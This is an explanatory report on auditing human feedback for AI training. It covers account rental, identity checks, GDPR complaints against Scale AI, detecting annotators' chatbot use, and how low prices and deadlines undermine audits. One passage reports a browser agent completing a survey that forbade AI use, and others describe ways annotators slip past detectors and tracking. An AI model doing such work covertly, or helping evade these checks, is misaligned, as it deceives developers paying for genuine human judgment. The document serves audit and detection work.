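Vendors already have several ways to check identity. Each one establishes something narrower than "this person made these judgments".

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and tax number | The document appears valid, and someone supplied it | Whether its owner does any of the work |
| Selfie or video matched to the document | The owner was probably present at that moment | Who works between checks |
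| Live interview or supervised test | The person on the call had the skill that day | Whether the same person does the tasks |
| Payment records | Who received the money first | Who earned it, and who got a share later |
| Device and location signals | Which device and connection the platform recorded | Who was using the device, and whether the location is real |
| Screen recording | What was on the screen | Who was sitting in front of it |

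In an ordinary account rental, the vendor pays the registered owner, who then pays the tasker privately, so the vendor's payment records are correct and don't reveal the rental. Comparing records across accounts can reveal more, such as twenty annotators in different cities who are all paid through one wallet, which would need explaining. Device signals are also better for finding clusters of accounts and sudden changes than for judging a single account, though these patterns can have innocent explanations, such as a couple sharing a laptop or an annotator travelling.

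A live conversation about recent work comes closest to showing that a particular annotator made a particular judgment. The auditor confirms the annotator's identity, shows her a comparison recorded as hers from the day before, and asks why she chose as she did. Someone who didn't do the work will often struggle to answer, but an honest annotator who judged 200 comparisons that day may not remember this one either. Having her judge a few similar items during the call would help. Such calls take time, and the confidentiality terms in many annotators' contracts would have to allow them. They also can't establish whether she had a chatbot's help.

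Most of the checks in the table happen at sign-up, when a rented account is least likely to look suspicious. Repeating them without warning is more effective, but it also flags some honest people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are rented. An honest annotator passes a surprise face check 98 percent of the time, and may fail because of bad light or a broken camera. A rented account passes 80 percent of the time, because the owner is often nearby. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that each check is independent of the last.

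After ten checks, about 45 of the 50 rented accounts and about 174 of the 950 honest annotators will have failed at least once. If the vendor bans everyone who fails once, four out of five of the people it bans will have done nothing wrong. If it waits for a second failure, it bans only about 15 honest annotators but catches just 31 of the rented accounts. Most of the accounts a vendor reports banning for fraud may therefore belong to honest annotators.

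An auditor has an easier task than the vendor, because she can estimate the share of rented accounts without reaching a verdict on every one. She can pick 200 active accounts at random and ask each user for a video call within the hour. Suppose 180 people pass, four are clearly the wrong person, and 16 never answer. Then at least 2 percent of the sampled accounts are being used by the wrong person, and the figure rises to 10 percent if the 16 were also the wrong people. The auditor should report both numbers. Leaving out the 16 would favor the vendor, since people using someone else's account have the most reason not to answer. The auditor also has to make the calls herself, because a vendor that chooses the time or the accounts could warn people first, as factory managers did.

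### The privacy objection

Repeated checks mean collecting a lot of information about people who are mostly honest. On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over its treatment of Outlier's workers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb accuses the company of collecting "huge amounts of personal data" and of making workers submit to invasive biometric checks to earn money. The group says this violates the workers' fundamental right to data protection.

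Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that each complaint is on behalf of one worker and relies on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The complaints are about advertising and analytics trackers on the platform, repeated face checks by the verification company Persona, and Scale's alleged failure to answer workers who asked for their own data.

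Some of the evidence comes from a report by the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works. According to Carrer's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), they interviewed 35 people and identified 16 tracking tools, which sent data to outside companies, including social networks and AI developers. According to the filings described in EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), one Dutch worker's network traffic on May 22 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. The French complaint alleges that one tool, Fullstory, logged cursor activity and keyboard input.

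Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters, according to a summary by EconoTimes. The company said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It described screen recording as a separate tool that contributors on some projects switch on themselves. As of November 3, no regulator had found any wrongdoing.

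Consent is a weaker defense of screen recording than it sounds. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) cites an August notice in which Scale says it relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent under the GDPR for this monitoring. That legal ground requires weighing a company's needs against people's rights. Contributors may refuse, but they then can't do paid sessions on the projects that require monitoring. The notice also allows Scale to suspend an account or withhold payment after automated detection, in severe cases based on a single image. Surprise checks can easily flag honest people, so annotators have good reason to want a human review and a way to appeal.

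The three kinds of data collection differ greatly in how useful they are to an auditor. Advertising trackers that send LinkedIn or TikTok the page a worker has open don't show who did the work, so a vendor could remove them without weakening its provenance claims. Screen recording can show how someone worked, but Scale says its tool can't capture webcam footage, so the images don't identify the person. The main conflict between privacy and provenance is over face checks, because they do help establish identity. If a regulator restricted them, account rental would be harder to detect. noyb could still be right, because a useful check can collect more personal data than the law allows.

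What an auditor can check depends on how long the vendor keeps its records. Popular AI reports that Scale normally deletes screen images after seven days and may keep screen video for 90 days, unless an exception applies. It may keep identity-verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. An auditor who arrives six months after a delivery could therefore confirm that a contributor's face once matched a passport, but would find few recordings of the work. Keeping all the records longer would help the auditor but reduce every contributor's privacy.

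Checking a random sample while the work is going on avoids some of this conflict. The auditor in the earlier example needs a short call with each of 200 people, and she needs to record only whether each one passed, failed or didn't answer. Nobody has to film the other annotators or store images of their faces. She can then estimate what share of accounts the right people were using during the audit, but she can't establish who made any particular judgment in the file.

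## Can an auditor tell human feedback from machine output?

An annotator can pass every identity check and still use a chatbot to choose her answers. She signs in to her own account, copies the two replies about the café plan into ChatGPT, asks which is better, and submits its choice as the human opinion the developer paid for.

This seems to happen often on OpenAI's projects, despite a ban. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that it is the quickest way to get fired. The contractor with the termination letter said, "I just needed a little boost", and described feeling no joy in the work. Money is another motive. A chatbot raises an annotator's hourly earnings if the vendor pays by the task, and helps her meet any time targets if it pays by the hour.

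Chatbot output can also look better than honest work. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) paid people to summarize medical abstracts. Summaries that the team's software classified as machine-written kept 40 percent of the essential keywords, compared with 31 percent for those it classified as human. A vendor that rewards annotators for thoroughness may therefore favor those who use chatbots against its rules.

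The machine-written summaries were also much more alike. This similarity is the main harm when feedback is about values, because annotators who all consult one chatbot provide little more than a single opinion, which the developer could have bought from the chatbot's maker for far less. Hidden traits passing from one model to another are a smaller worry.

### Scale AI's work for Google

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarizes the best-known case, which Inc. magazine reported in June 2025 from internal Scale AI documents and interviews with former contractors. Scale ran a program called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI systems, and was supposed to staff it with specialists. Over 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam. The term covered gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated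 thought processes", meaning a chatbot had written the reasoning the expert was supposed to supply.

A former manager who had reviewed contributors' work said there were no background checks. Google required certain degrees for some projects, but nobody verified them. The manager recalled Scale's staff assigning 800 spammers to one team at once, and said there weren't enough people to track them down. According to former contractors, many spammers got paid anyway, and some of those Scale caught came back using a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

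Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This rule would have excluded honest people there and given them a reason to rent a foreign account. Scale also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing.

Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. The documents and the denial are partly compatible, because contributors could have submitted a lot of spam that Scale then removed. The manager's account gives reason to doubt that Scale removed all of it, but the reporting doesn't show how much reached Google. To find out, an auditor would have had to examine the delivered files as well as Scale's internal complaints about spam.

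Scale AI now describes more elaborate checks in *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale*, including one that estimates how likely it is that another model wrote a response and one that looks for unusual behavior on the platform. Partner labs accept 97 percent of Scale's data on the first pass, according to API Evangelist's summary of the post, also titled *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026). This shows that the labs are satisfied, but they may be no better than Scale at recognizing a chatbot's work.

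### How often people use chatbots

The first widely cited measurement, from June 2023, is now mostly of historical interest. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) collected 46 summaries of medical abstracts from 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They estimated that chatbots had helped write between 33 and 46 percent of the summaries, depending on the confidence threshold they set for their detection software. A later study, in July 2023, used Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, and put the share at about a third.

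In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) paid people in the United States to answer a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They classed a participant as a suspected chatbot user if the person admitted using one, copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or pasted something for every question that needed a written answer.

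| Study | Task and sample | Method | Estimated chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, MTurk, June 2023 | 46 summaries of medical abstracts | Text classifier, checked against keystrokes | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific, July 2023 | Same task, 168 people | Text classifier, checked against copying | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific, summer 2025 | Five-minute survey, 50 people | Copy-paste records and self-reports | 8% |
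| Xu and Malkin, MTurk, summer 2025 | Same survey, 49 people | Copy-paste records and self-reports | 84% |

The last two rows come from the same survey with the same entry requirements, so the choice of platform matters a great deal. About 41 percent of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together. The Prolific figure represents only four people, so the true rate there could plausibly be from 2 to 19 percent.

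None of these studies measured professional annotators who compare chatbot answers. They earn more than survey participants and have more to lose if they are caught using a chatbot, but many also do longer and harder tasks. Chatbot use ranged from rare to nearly universal in these studies, so an auditor has to measure it at each vendor instead of assuming a typical rate.

Asking people whether they used a chatbot is unreliable. All four suspected users on Prolific denied it. In a second experiment with 720 people on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues found strong signs of chatbot use by 31, such as text from ChatGPT's web page in a submission, but only 11 of the 31 admitted it. Researchers who run such studies often notice the problem but don't know its size. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had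 collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they believed came from chatbots. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey, though nobody had told them not to.

### Text detectors and false alarms

A text detector estimates from the wording whether a model wrote a passage. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers in the first MTurk study had generated with ChatGPT. The researchers then trained their own detector on summaries of the same abstracts, some written by ChatGPT and others by people before ChatGPT existed. In tests, this detector was right 97 to 99 percent of the time.

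An auditor would struggle to match that result today. A new annotation task has no archive of answers from before chatbots, and annotators use many models, with instructions the auditor doesn't know. Velutharambath and colleagues note that detectors become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text or when it differs from what the detector was trained on. Text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to classify. Cox obtained the internal guidance for reviewers on OpenAI's projects, which bans detection tools as unreliable.

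As with surprise face checks, even a fairly good detector produces many false accusations when most of the work is honest. Suppose a vendor delivers 1,000 written explanations, 100 of them written by chatbots. A detector that catches 90 percent of the machine-written explanations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human ones will flag 90 machine-written explanations and 45 human ones, so one in three flagged explanations is human work. If chatbots had written only 2 percent of the explanations, nearly three in four of those flagged would be human work.

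These errors have consequences for annotators. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes Scale spreadsheets, found by Business Insider, that labeled some contractors as "cheating". Other files listed people who had been "mistakenly banned". The files don't show how many of the bans came from AI detection.

An auditor can use the same detector to estimate how much of a delivery is machine-written without accusing anyone, just as she can estimate the share of rented accounts. In the example, the detector flags 13.5 percent of the items. Subtracting the 5 percent false-alarm rate leaves 8.5 percent. Dividing that by 0.85, the difference between the detector's 90 percent detection rate and its false-alarm rate, gives the true share, 10 percent. Veselovsky and colleagues made this kind of correction on Prolific.

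The correction works only if the auditor knows the detector's error rates. If the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of human work instead of 5, the same 135 flagged items imply that chatbots wrote about 4 percent of the delivery. If it wrongly flags 5 percent but catches only 60 percent of machine text, the share is about 15 percent. A customer can't reliably estimate this share from a vendor's detection result unless the vendor also reports error rates measured on similar work.

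Checking many items from one annotator helps if the errors are unrelated. With the original error rates, an honest annotator who submits 20 explanations has about a 0.3 percent chance of having five or more flagged. For someone who used a chatbot for half of them, the chance is about 99.99 percent. But a person who naturally writes tidy, formal prose may be flagged repeatedly for the same reason, and checking more of her work would strengthen the false case against her. People have also started using words that chatbots favor, according to research that Xu and Malkin cite, which makes these repeated false flags more likely.

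OpenAI's contractors rely on human reviewers instead. Under the guidance, reviewers must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and they look for signs such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. They may not tell an annotator why they suspect her, since that would make machine output easier to hide. This rule is sensible for catching people, but an annotator who doesn't know the evidence can't easily show that it's wrong.

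### Why a single letter reveals so little

Text detectors cannot tell whether an annotator or a chatbot compared two responses if the submission is only the letter of the preferred one. The letter B is identical either way, so improving the detectors would not help. This is a serious gap because comparisons are a common form of feedback.

If annotators have to explain their choices, a detector can examine the explanations, but the source of an explanation doesn't reliably show who or what made the choice. An annotator may weigh the two café replies carefully, pick B and then have a chatbot write the explanation because she dislikes writing in English. The detector would flag her even though she supplied the human judgment the developer wanted. Another annotator may let the chatbot choose and then explain the choice in her own words, and the detector would pass her.

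The survey about drones may show a third combination. It included a multiple-choice question to check whether people had understood a passage. Xu and Malkin tried the question on three leading chatbots, which answered it correctly, but only 67 percent of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 91 percent of everyone else. Some of the suspected users had probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly on the rest. An annotator who did the same would submit a fluent explanation for a random choice.

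This comparison needs some caution because 41 of the 46 suspected chatbot users came from MTurk, while 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific. The difference may partly reflect who uses each platform. The same problem affects the study's other comparisons, including its finding that 11 percent of the suspected chatbot answers asked for drone data to be deleted, compared with 30 percent of the others.

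A long series of choices contains more information than a single choice. An auditor could run popular chatbots on the comparisons an annotator judged and compare their choices with hers. Suppose honest annotators agree with a certain chatbot 70 percent of the time. An annotator who copies its answer on half of her comparisons and judges the rest herself would agree with it 85 percent of the time, a noticeable difference over 100 comparisons. But some honest people share a chatbot's tastes, and a chatbot may choose differently if someone words the request differently. A close match is therefore a reason to talk to the annotator, but it is far too weak to justify dismissing her.

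### Keystrokes, clocks and screens

Records of how someone worked avoid some of these problems. Copying and pasting was the most useful signal in Xu and Malkin's study. One participant pasted in the words "Ask ChatGPT", which come from a button in ChatGPT's interface, and deleted them before submitting. Almost a third of participants copied or pasted something, so pasting alone is weak evidence, and Xu and Malkin looked for particular combinations instead. They had no independent way to confirm who had used a chatbot, so nobody knows the method's error rates.

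An annotator who only chooses between two replies has no text to paste in. The platform can still record her copying both replies, but if she photographs the screen with her phone, it will record only a pause and a click.

Response time is a less reliable sign of chatbot use than many people assume. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen chatbot answers, 28 took unusually fast work as a sign. Yet suspected users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no support to the idea that chatbot users are unusually fast. A click four seconds after two long replies appear does show that nobody read them properly, whether a person or a machine made the choice.

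Vendors can also make chatbots harder to use. In the larger Prolific experiment, asking people directly not to use one and showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 28 to 16 percent. Blocking copy and paste had a similar effect, but it also removes the best evidence for identifying people who still use one. When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on MTurk, 29 percent of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to questions that needed a sentence. Another 14 percent had no typing records at all, perhaps because they had disabled the page's tracking code.

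Odd questions may work better than obstacles. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected chatbot users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153. An auditor could slip such questions into ordinary work, but they would stop being useful once annotators learned about them.

Software agents that operate a web browser by themselves are a newer problem. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three of them attempt the survey. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude refused in all 30 attempts at a version that asked people not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version seven times out of 30. When the agents finished a survey, they nearly always answered truthfully that AI had filled it in. These refusals and disclosures are a weak safeguard, because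 newer agents may act differently and an annotator can look for one that doesn't refuse. Claude's agent also entered text without producing any keystroke records. A paragraph that appears without typing or pasting is suspicious, but this check doesn't help when annotators only click on A or B, because clicking involves no typing.

Supervision provides stronger evidence. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, and browsers that block other programs, like those some universities use for exams. Neither would stop someone from consulting a phone beside the keyboard. Mercor requires time-tracking software, which a spokeswoman described as a way to make sure contractors aren't cutting corners, according to Futurism. This software provides even weaker evidence if annotators can switch it off, as the retail expert in Dzieza's article did before opening ChatGPT.

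Supervising annotators in a room, or over a video call with a second camera showing the desk, would close most of these gaps. It would be expensive and intrusive for everyday work, but an auditor needs only a sample. Detectors also lack recent answers to the same task that certainly came from people. Supervised work would supply them, and the auditor could use them to measure a detector's false alarms. She could also compare annotators' supervised choices with their usual ones, though people may judge more carefully when someone is watching.

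### Tracing a trained model back to its data

Another group of tests examines the finished model to infer what data it was trained on. These tests are usually meant to help a dataset's owner show that someone used it without permission. The standard approach, called membership inference, checks whether a model predicts particular passages unusually well, as it might if it had seen them in training.

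Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, show how an audit can misidentify training data. They trained a small model on real conversations between patients and doctors, then tested whether membership inference could distinguish these from ChatGPT-written conversations that weren't used in training. When they paraphrased the real conversations before training, the test wrongly identified the ChatGPT conversations as the training data, because chatbot text is simpler and more predictable.

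Their alternative compares whole collections of text. It has the model generate many samples, measures how closely their meaning and vocabulary match a reference dataset, and tests whether the similarity is too great to be a coincidence. In medical and legal experiments, this worked better than earlier methods, even when the trainer had paraphrased the data or passed its content through another model first. Words typical of the original conversations, such as "query" and "consult", kept appearing in the model's output.

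An outside auditor could use such a test to check whether a developer had trained on a certain vendor's written answers. The test couldn't identify which answers came from chatbots, because it gives one result for the whole dataset. An auditor might instead look for a chatbot's habits in the finished model, but a model can pick those up from many sources, including web pages in its earliest training. Huang and colleagues tested models trained to imitate text, whereas comparisons affect a model only through which answers they reward. Their experiments therefore don't show whether choices an annotator copied from a chatbot would leave a recognizable trace.

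### Records that nobody can quietly change

Auditors can learn little from the finished work, so they depend on records made while annotators are working, which a vendor could alter before an audit. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible.

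Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry = H(hash of previous entry, position in the log, content of entry)

Suppose entry 500 records that a certain account chose B at 2:03 p.m., and the vendor later changes B to A. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the vendor recalculates that hash, entry 501 no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the log. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested software of this kind by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries 2,000 times, and the software detected every change. Checking a log of 100,000 entries took about 1.2 seconds, so computing time is not a major obstacle.

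A vendor that controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, it has to regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, such as the developer or a public timestamp service. It then can't change any entry made before the last handover without being discovered. Labeling markets that keep their records on a blockchain use a more elaborate version of the same idea.

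The log can't establish whether an entry was true when the vendor recorded it. Nakrani states this as an assumption of the design. If the annotator got the letter B from ChatGPT, the log will show only that her account submitted B at 2:03 p.m. Similarly, a factory could keep falsified payroll records in such a log for years, and every entry would pass verification.

The logs would still stop some kinds of fraud. A vendor couldn't invent six months of review records in the week before an audit, or delete the entries of annotators it had banned to make its error rate look lower. The vendor could also log a hash of each screen recording, which would let an auditor confirm that a recording was the original without storing any images in the log. But the auditor would need the recording itself, and Scale normally deletes its screen images after seven days.

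## Do low prices and short deadlines defeat audits?

A vendor's log might show that an annotator spent five minutes comparing two long replies. An auditor who read it could fault the vendor for rushing her, without learning that the developer's price covered only five minutes. Critics of factory audits have made a similar complaint about clothing brands. Their argument has four premises:

1. Buyers require suppliers to follow a code of conduct, but set prices or deadlines that make following it unaffordable.
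2. Suppliers accept the orders anyway and cut corners.
3. They hide this from auditors, because an honest audit could cost them the next order.
4. Auditors examine the supplier and not the buyer's terms, so the cause remains whatever they correct.

Even if all this is true, a good auditor can still find violations, as investigators have done by interviewing workers away from the factory. But suppliers will have more reason to hide violations, which will tend to come back after the auditor leaves. Plenty of evidence shows that suppliers deceive auditors, and the main dispute is over how far the buyers' terms are to blame.

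### Prices and deadlines in Bangladesh

Bangladesh exports more clothing than any country except China. *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains* (Anner, 2019) describes two kinds of pressure on Bangladeshi factories. In a price squeeze, brands pay less for the same goods. In a sourcing squeeze, they shorten deadlines, vary the size of their orders and change specifications at short notice.

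After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, Bangladesh raised its minimum wage from $39 to $68 a month, and new safety programs required factories to pay for repairs. Prices didn't rise to cover these costs. US trade data show that the price of cotton trousers from Bangladesh fell by about 10 percent from 2015 to 2017, while the price of cotton rose by 22 percent.

Anner's team also surveyed 223 factories in 2016 and 2017. The average price of a garment, including fabric, labor and transport to the port, had fallen from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016. The time allowed to make and ship an order had dropped from 93 days to 86. Eighty-seven percent of suppliers said their buyers hadn't raised prices in response to the higher minimum wage. Some of the others said the price increase lasted only one round of orders. Eighty-one percent of suppliers said buyers at least sometimes changed the specifications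 after production started.

Profit margins fell by 13.3 percent, to an average of 7.69 percent. If that is a relative change, as it appears to be, the average was about 8.9 percent in 2011. Profit per garment would then have fallen by roughly 9 cents while the price fell by 39 cents, so factories must have cut their costs by about 30 cents per garment. Some of that saving probably came from cheaper cotton. Cotton prices spiked in 2011, so that year is a poor baseline. The trouser prices are better evidence of a squeeze because they fell while cotton was getting more expensive.

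In 2017 the team interviewed 188 garment workers at home. The workers averaged 63 hours a week, and 77 percent said their overtime was compulsory. Women took home about 37 cents an hour and men 44 cents, including overtime pay and bonuses.

### How much of this did buyers cause?

Anner compares prices with the Labour Rights Indicators, which score countries from 0 to 10 on violations of workers' rights to organize, bargain and strike. Bangladesh's score has generally worsened since 2000 as the price of its trousers has fallen. This fits the argument, but many other things changed in those years. A government that suppresses unions could also cause lower prices, since it keeps wages low and lets factories accept less. Comparing prices and hours at each factory would be more informative, but Anner surveyed factories and workers separately, so the results don't show whether people worked longest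 where prices had fallen most.

An international comparison in the same article doesn't show that low prices made any factory worse. Among the ten largest exporters of clothing to the United States, countries with serious violations supplied 43 percent of US imports in 2005 and 71 percent in 2015. But China and Vietnam, which had the worst possible score in both years, accounted for 23 points of that 28-point increase. The scores of India and Indonesia improved. Buyers were therefore moving orders to countries that already repressed unions, which is troubling.

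Some of Anner's evidence also supports the view that weak law is to blame. Factories that paid 51 cents an hour, a fraction of what workers needed to live on, complied fully with Bangladeshi law, so an auditor checking legal wages would have passed them. After Rana Plaza, when foreign governments were watching, the number of unions applying for recognition rose from 12 in 2012 to 392 in 2014, then fell again as attention faded. Buyers hadn't started paying more, so the rise came from political pressure rather than higher prices. Anner agrees that governments have a crucial role, but argues that they keep standards low partly because they fear losing orders. In 2018, for example, Cambodia's prime minister told workers that employers would leave if the minimum wage kept rising.

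Others put more of the blame on weak management, since a badly planned factory will need overtime almost regardless of what buyers pay. The subcontracting data fit this view, because a factory's recent behavior predicted unauthorized subcontracting much better than a low price did. But buyers also make planning harder. Suppliers told Anner that orders were irregular, and those who fear an idle month may accept more work than they can handle. Nike has acknowledged that each change of style lowers a factory's productivity and increases the hours it needs.

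The claim that compliance is "unaffordable" is too broad for the whole industry, since the average factory in the survey made a profit. It is more plausible for particular orders. Anner cites an International Labour Organization survey in which 52 percent of Bangladeshi suppliers said they had sold goods below cost. There is good evidence that buyers left suppliers to absorb rising costs, but much less evidence of how many violations this caused.

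### Does better pay produce better feedback?

A shirt sewn during forced overtime may be as good as any other, so a brand can demand low prices and short deadlines from its suppliers without harming the product. But hurried feedback is more likely to be bad, which gives an AI developer a selfish reason to pay for enough time, provided it can tell when quality has dropped.

In an early study, reported in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led people on Amazon's MTurk to do more work but not better work. They suggested that people who were paid more also came to think their work was worth more, and so felt no more motivated than the others.

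Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 MTurk workers a base rate of 50 cents to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers learned after accepting the job that they would get an extra dollar whatever they did. These workers found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those who got no bonus. Offering the dollar only to workers who found enough mistakes had the same effect at lower cost.

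The experiment also tested whether workers try harder because they fear rejection, since a customer on MTurk can refuse to pay for bad work. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers who weren't offered a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee. The researchers think this explains why their results differ from those of Mason and Watts. In their view, people who don't know how good their work must be try harder when they have more money to lose, but Mason and Watts gave extra instructions that may have made the standard clear. Other studies that found no effect of pay used easy tasks, which people did well even for low pay.

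Catching 1.3 more mistakes out of 20 is still a modest return for tripling someone's pay. The researchers also found that bonuses help only on tasks where extra effort improves the result. Checking a long reply for false claims is probably such a task, but deciding which of two short jokes is ruder may not be.

Cutting pay may reduce quality and effort more than a low rate does. In another MTurk experiment, people did two tasks of the same type in a row. The amount paid had no effect alone on quality or effort, but both fell when the second task paid less than the first.

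Very high pay can have drawbacks too. MTurk workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said that higher pay and bonuses made them try harder. But one said that extremely high rates cause rushing, because everyone wants to finish as many tasks as possible before the tasks run out. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites research in which quality rose with pay up to a point and then declined.

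### Clear rules and what counts as accurate

Better instructions improved accuracy more than a bonus did in an experiment reported in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023). The 307 participants looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether each entrance was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group got only a general standard, that the entrance must be accessible without another person's help. A second group got detailed rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, and a third got an incomplete version of those rules. Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

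| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus, all instructions combined | 78.2% |
| Bonus, all instructions combined | 80.1% |
| Detailed rules and bonus | 86.7% |

The detailed rules raised accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points over the general standard, compared with about two points for the bonus. But one of the researchers had created the answer key by following the detailed rules, so people given the general standard were graded partly on rules they had never seen. For example, someone who thought a gentle ramp without a handrail was usable would have been marked wrong, though a wheelchair user might have agreed.

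The experiment is good evidence that clear rules help annotators give the answers a developer wants. That is an improvement when their job is to apply the developer's view of candor. But if the developer is paying to learn what the annotators themselves think, detailed rules could suppress that information.

Careful work also took longer. People with detailed rules spent 15 percent more time on each image than those with the general standard, and people offered the bonus spent 27 percent more than those without it. Laux and colleagues set no time limit, so they didn't test what happens when annotators can't take that extra time. But a developer that adds rules without allowing more time per task may lose some of the benefit.

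### What annotators say about deadlines and pay

Many annotators in the United States say they don't get enough time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors, draws on a survey of 160 data workers and 15 interviews. Of the workers surveyed, 69 percent had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

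One worker at the vendor Telus described checking YouTube videos for rule violations. A video could last three hours, but the worker said Telus allowed and paid for only five minutes of checking. At $14 an hour, a rate that two Telus workers reported, a worker who took ten minutes per video would earn $7 an hour. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform described tasks that expired after an hour, with no pay for anyone who hadn't finished. On another project, annotators had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. That rule gives annotators a reason to report a harmless answer as harmful.

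The instructions were often poor as well. Half of the respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat unclear, and another 36 percent said very unclear. About a quarter of respondents, and 56 percent of independent contractors, got no pay for training. The report says 87 percent were "regularly" assigned tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, but this includes people who said it happened only about once a month. For 46 percent, it happened several times a week or more.

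Some of the pressure seems to start with the buyer. A worker on Google projects recalled a manager warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because the vendor hadn't yet won the contract. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also describe a change Google made in late 2024 to its instructions for rating Gemini's answers. Google had encouraged raters to skip specialized answers they weren't qualified to judge, but began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who did so would be following instructions, so an auditor who examined only the vendor would find nothing wrong.

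Mercor's contractors describe similar pressure. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell. Katya's third project also required her to find prompts that would defeat the model, allowed no extra time and paid $8 an hour less than her first. Dzieza explains that data companies compete for eight-figure contracts from about half a dozen developers, which gives those developers a lot of bargaining power.

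The best-known pay cut came in November 2025, when Mercor replaced Musen, its Instagram tagging project for Meta, with Nova, which paid less. According to two tech workers cited in Futurism's *Short Changed*, the email inviting workers to Nova justified the lower rate by promising "steadier task volumes" and higher limits on weekly hours. Mercor's head of communications called the claims about the project "inaccurate", according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Workers also told Dzieza that Nova had no team leads and that Mercor had deleted the channels where they used to ask for help, so they may have had fewer ways to clear up confusing instructions.

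### From complaints to evidence in the labels

These accounts are credible evidence of how annotators experience the work, and their similarity across vendors makes them harder to dismiss. But they don't reliably show how common the problems are. The union and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Some respondents moderated content or wrote technical documents and gave no feedback on models.

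Nobody in these accounts measured the accuracy of the labels. Annotators who say a deadline is too short for accurate work may be right, but they may also overestimate how much extra time would help. The experiments did measure accuracy, but they used short tasks with answer keys and varied pay and instructions rather than deadlines. So a tight deadline plausibly affects how professional annotators judge a chatbot's candor, but nobody has yet measured that effect.

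A developer could measure the effect of short deadlines fairly cheaply by giving randomly chosen annotators different time limits for the same gold items. If the longer limit raised accuracy from 75 to 85 percent, about 250 answers under each limit would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, provided the answers were independent. For questions without an answer key, the developer could compare each group's overall choices with those of an unhurried panel.

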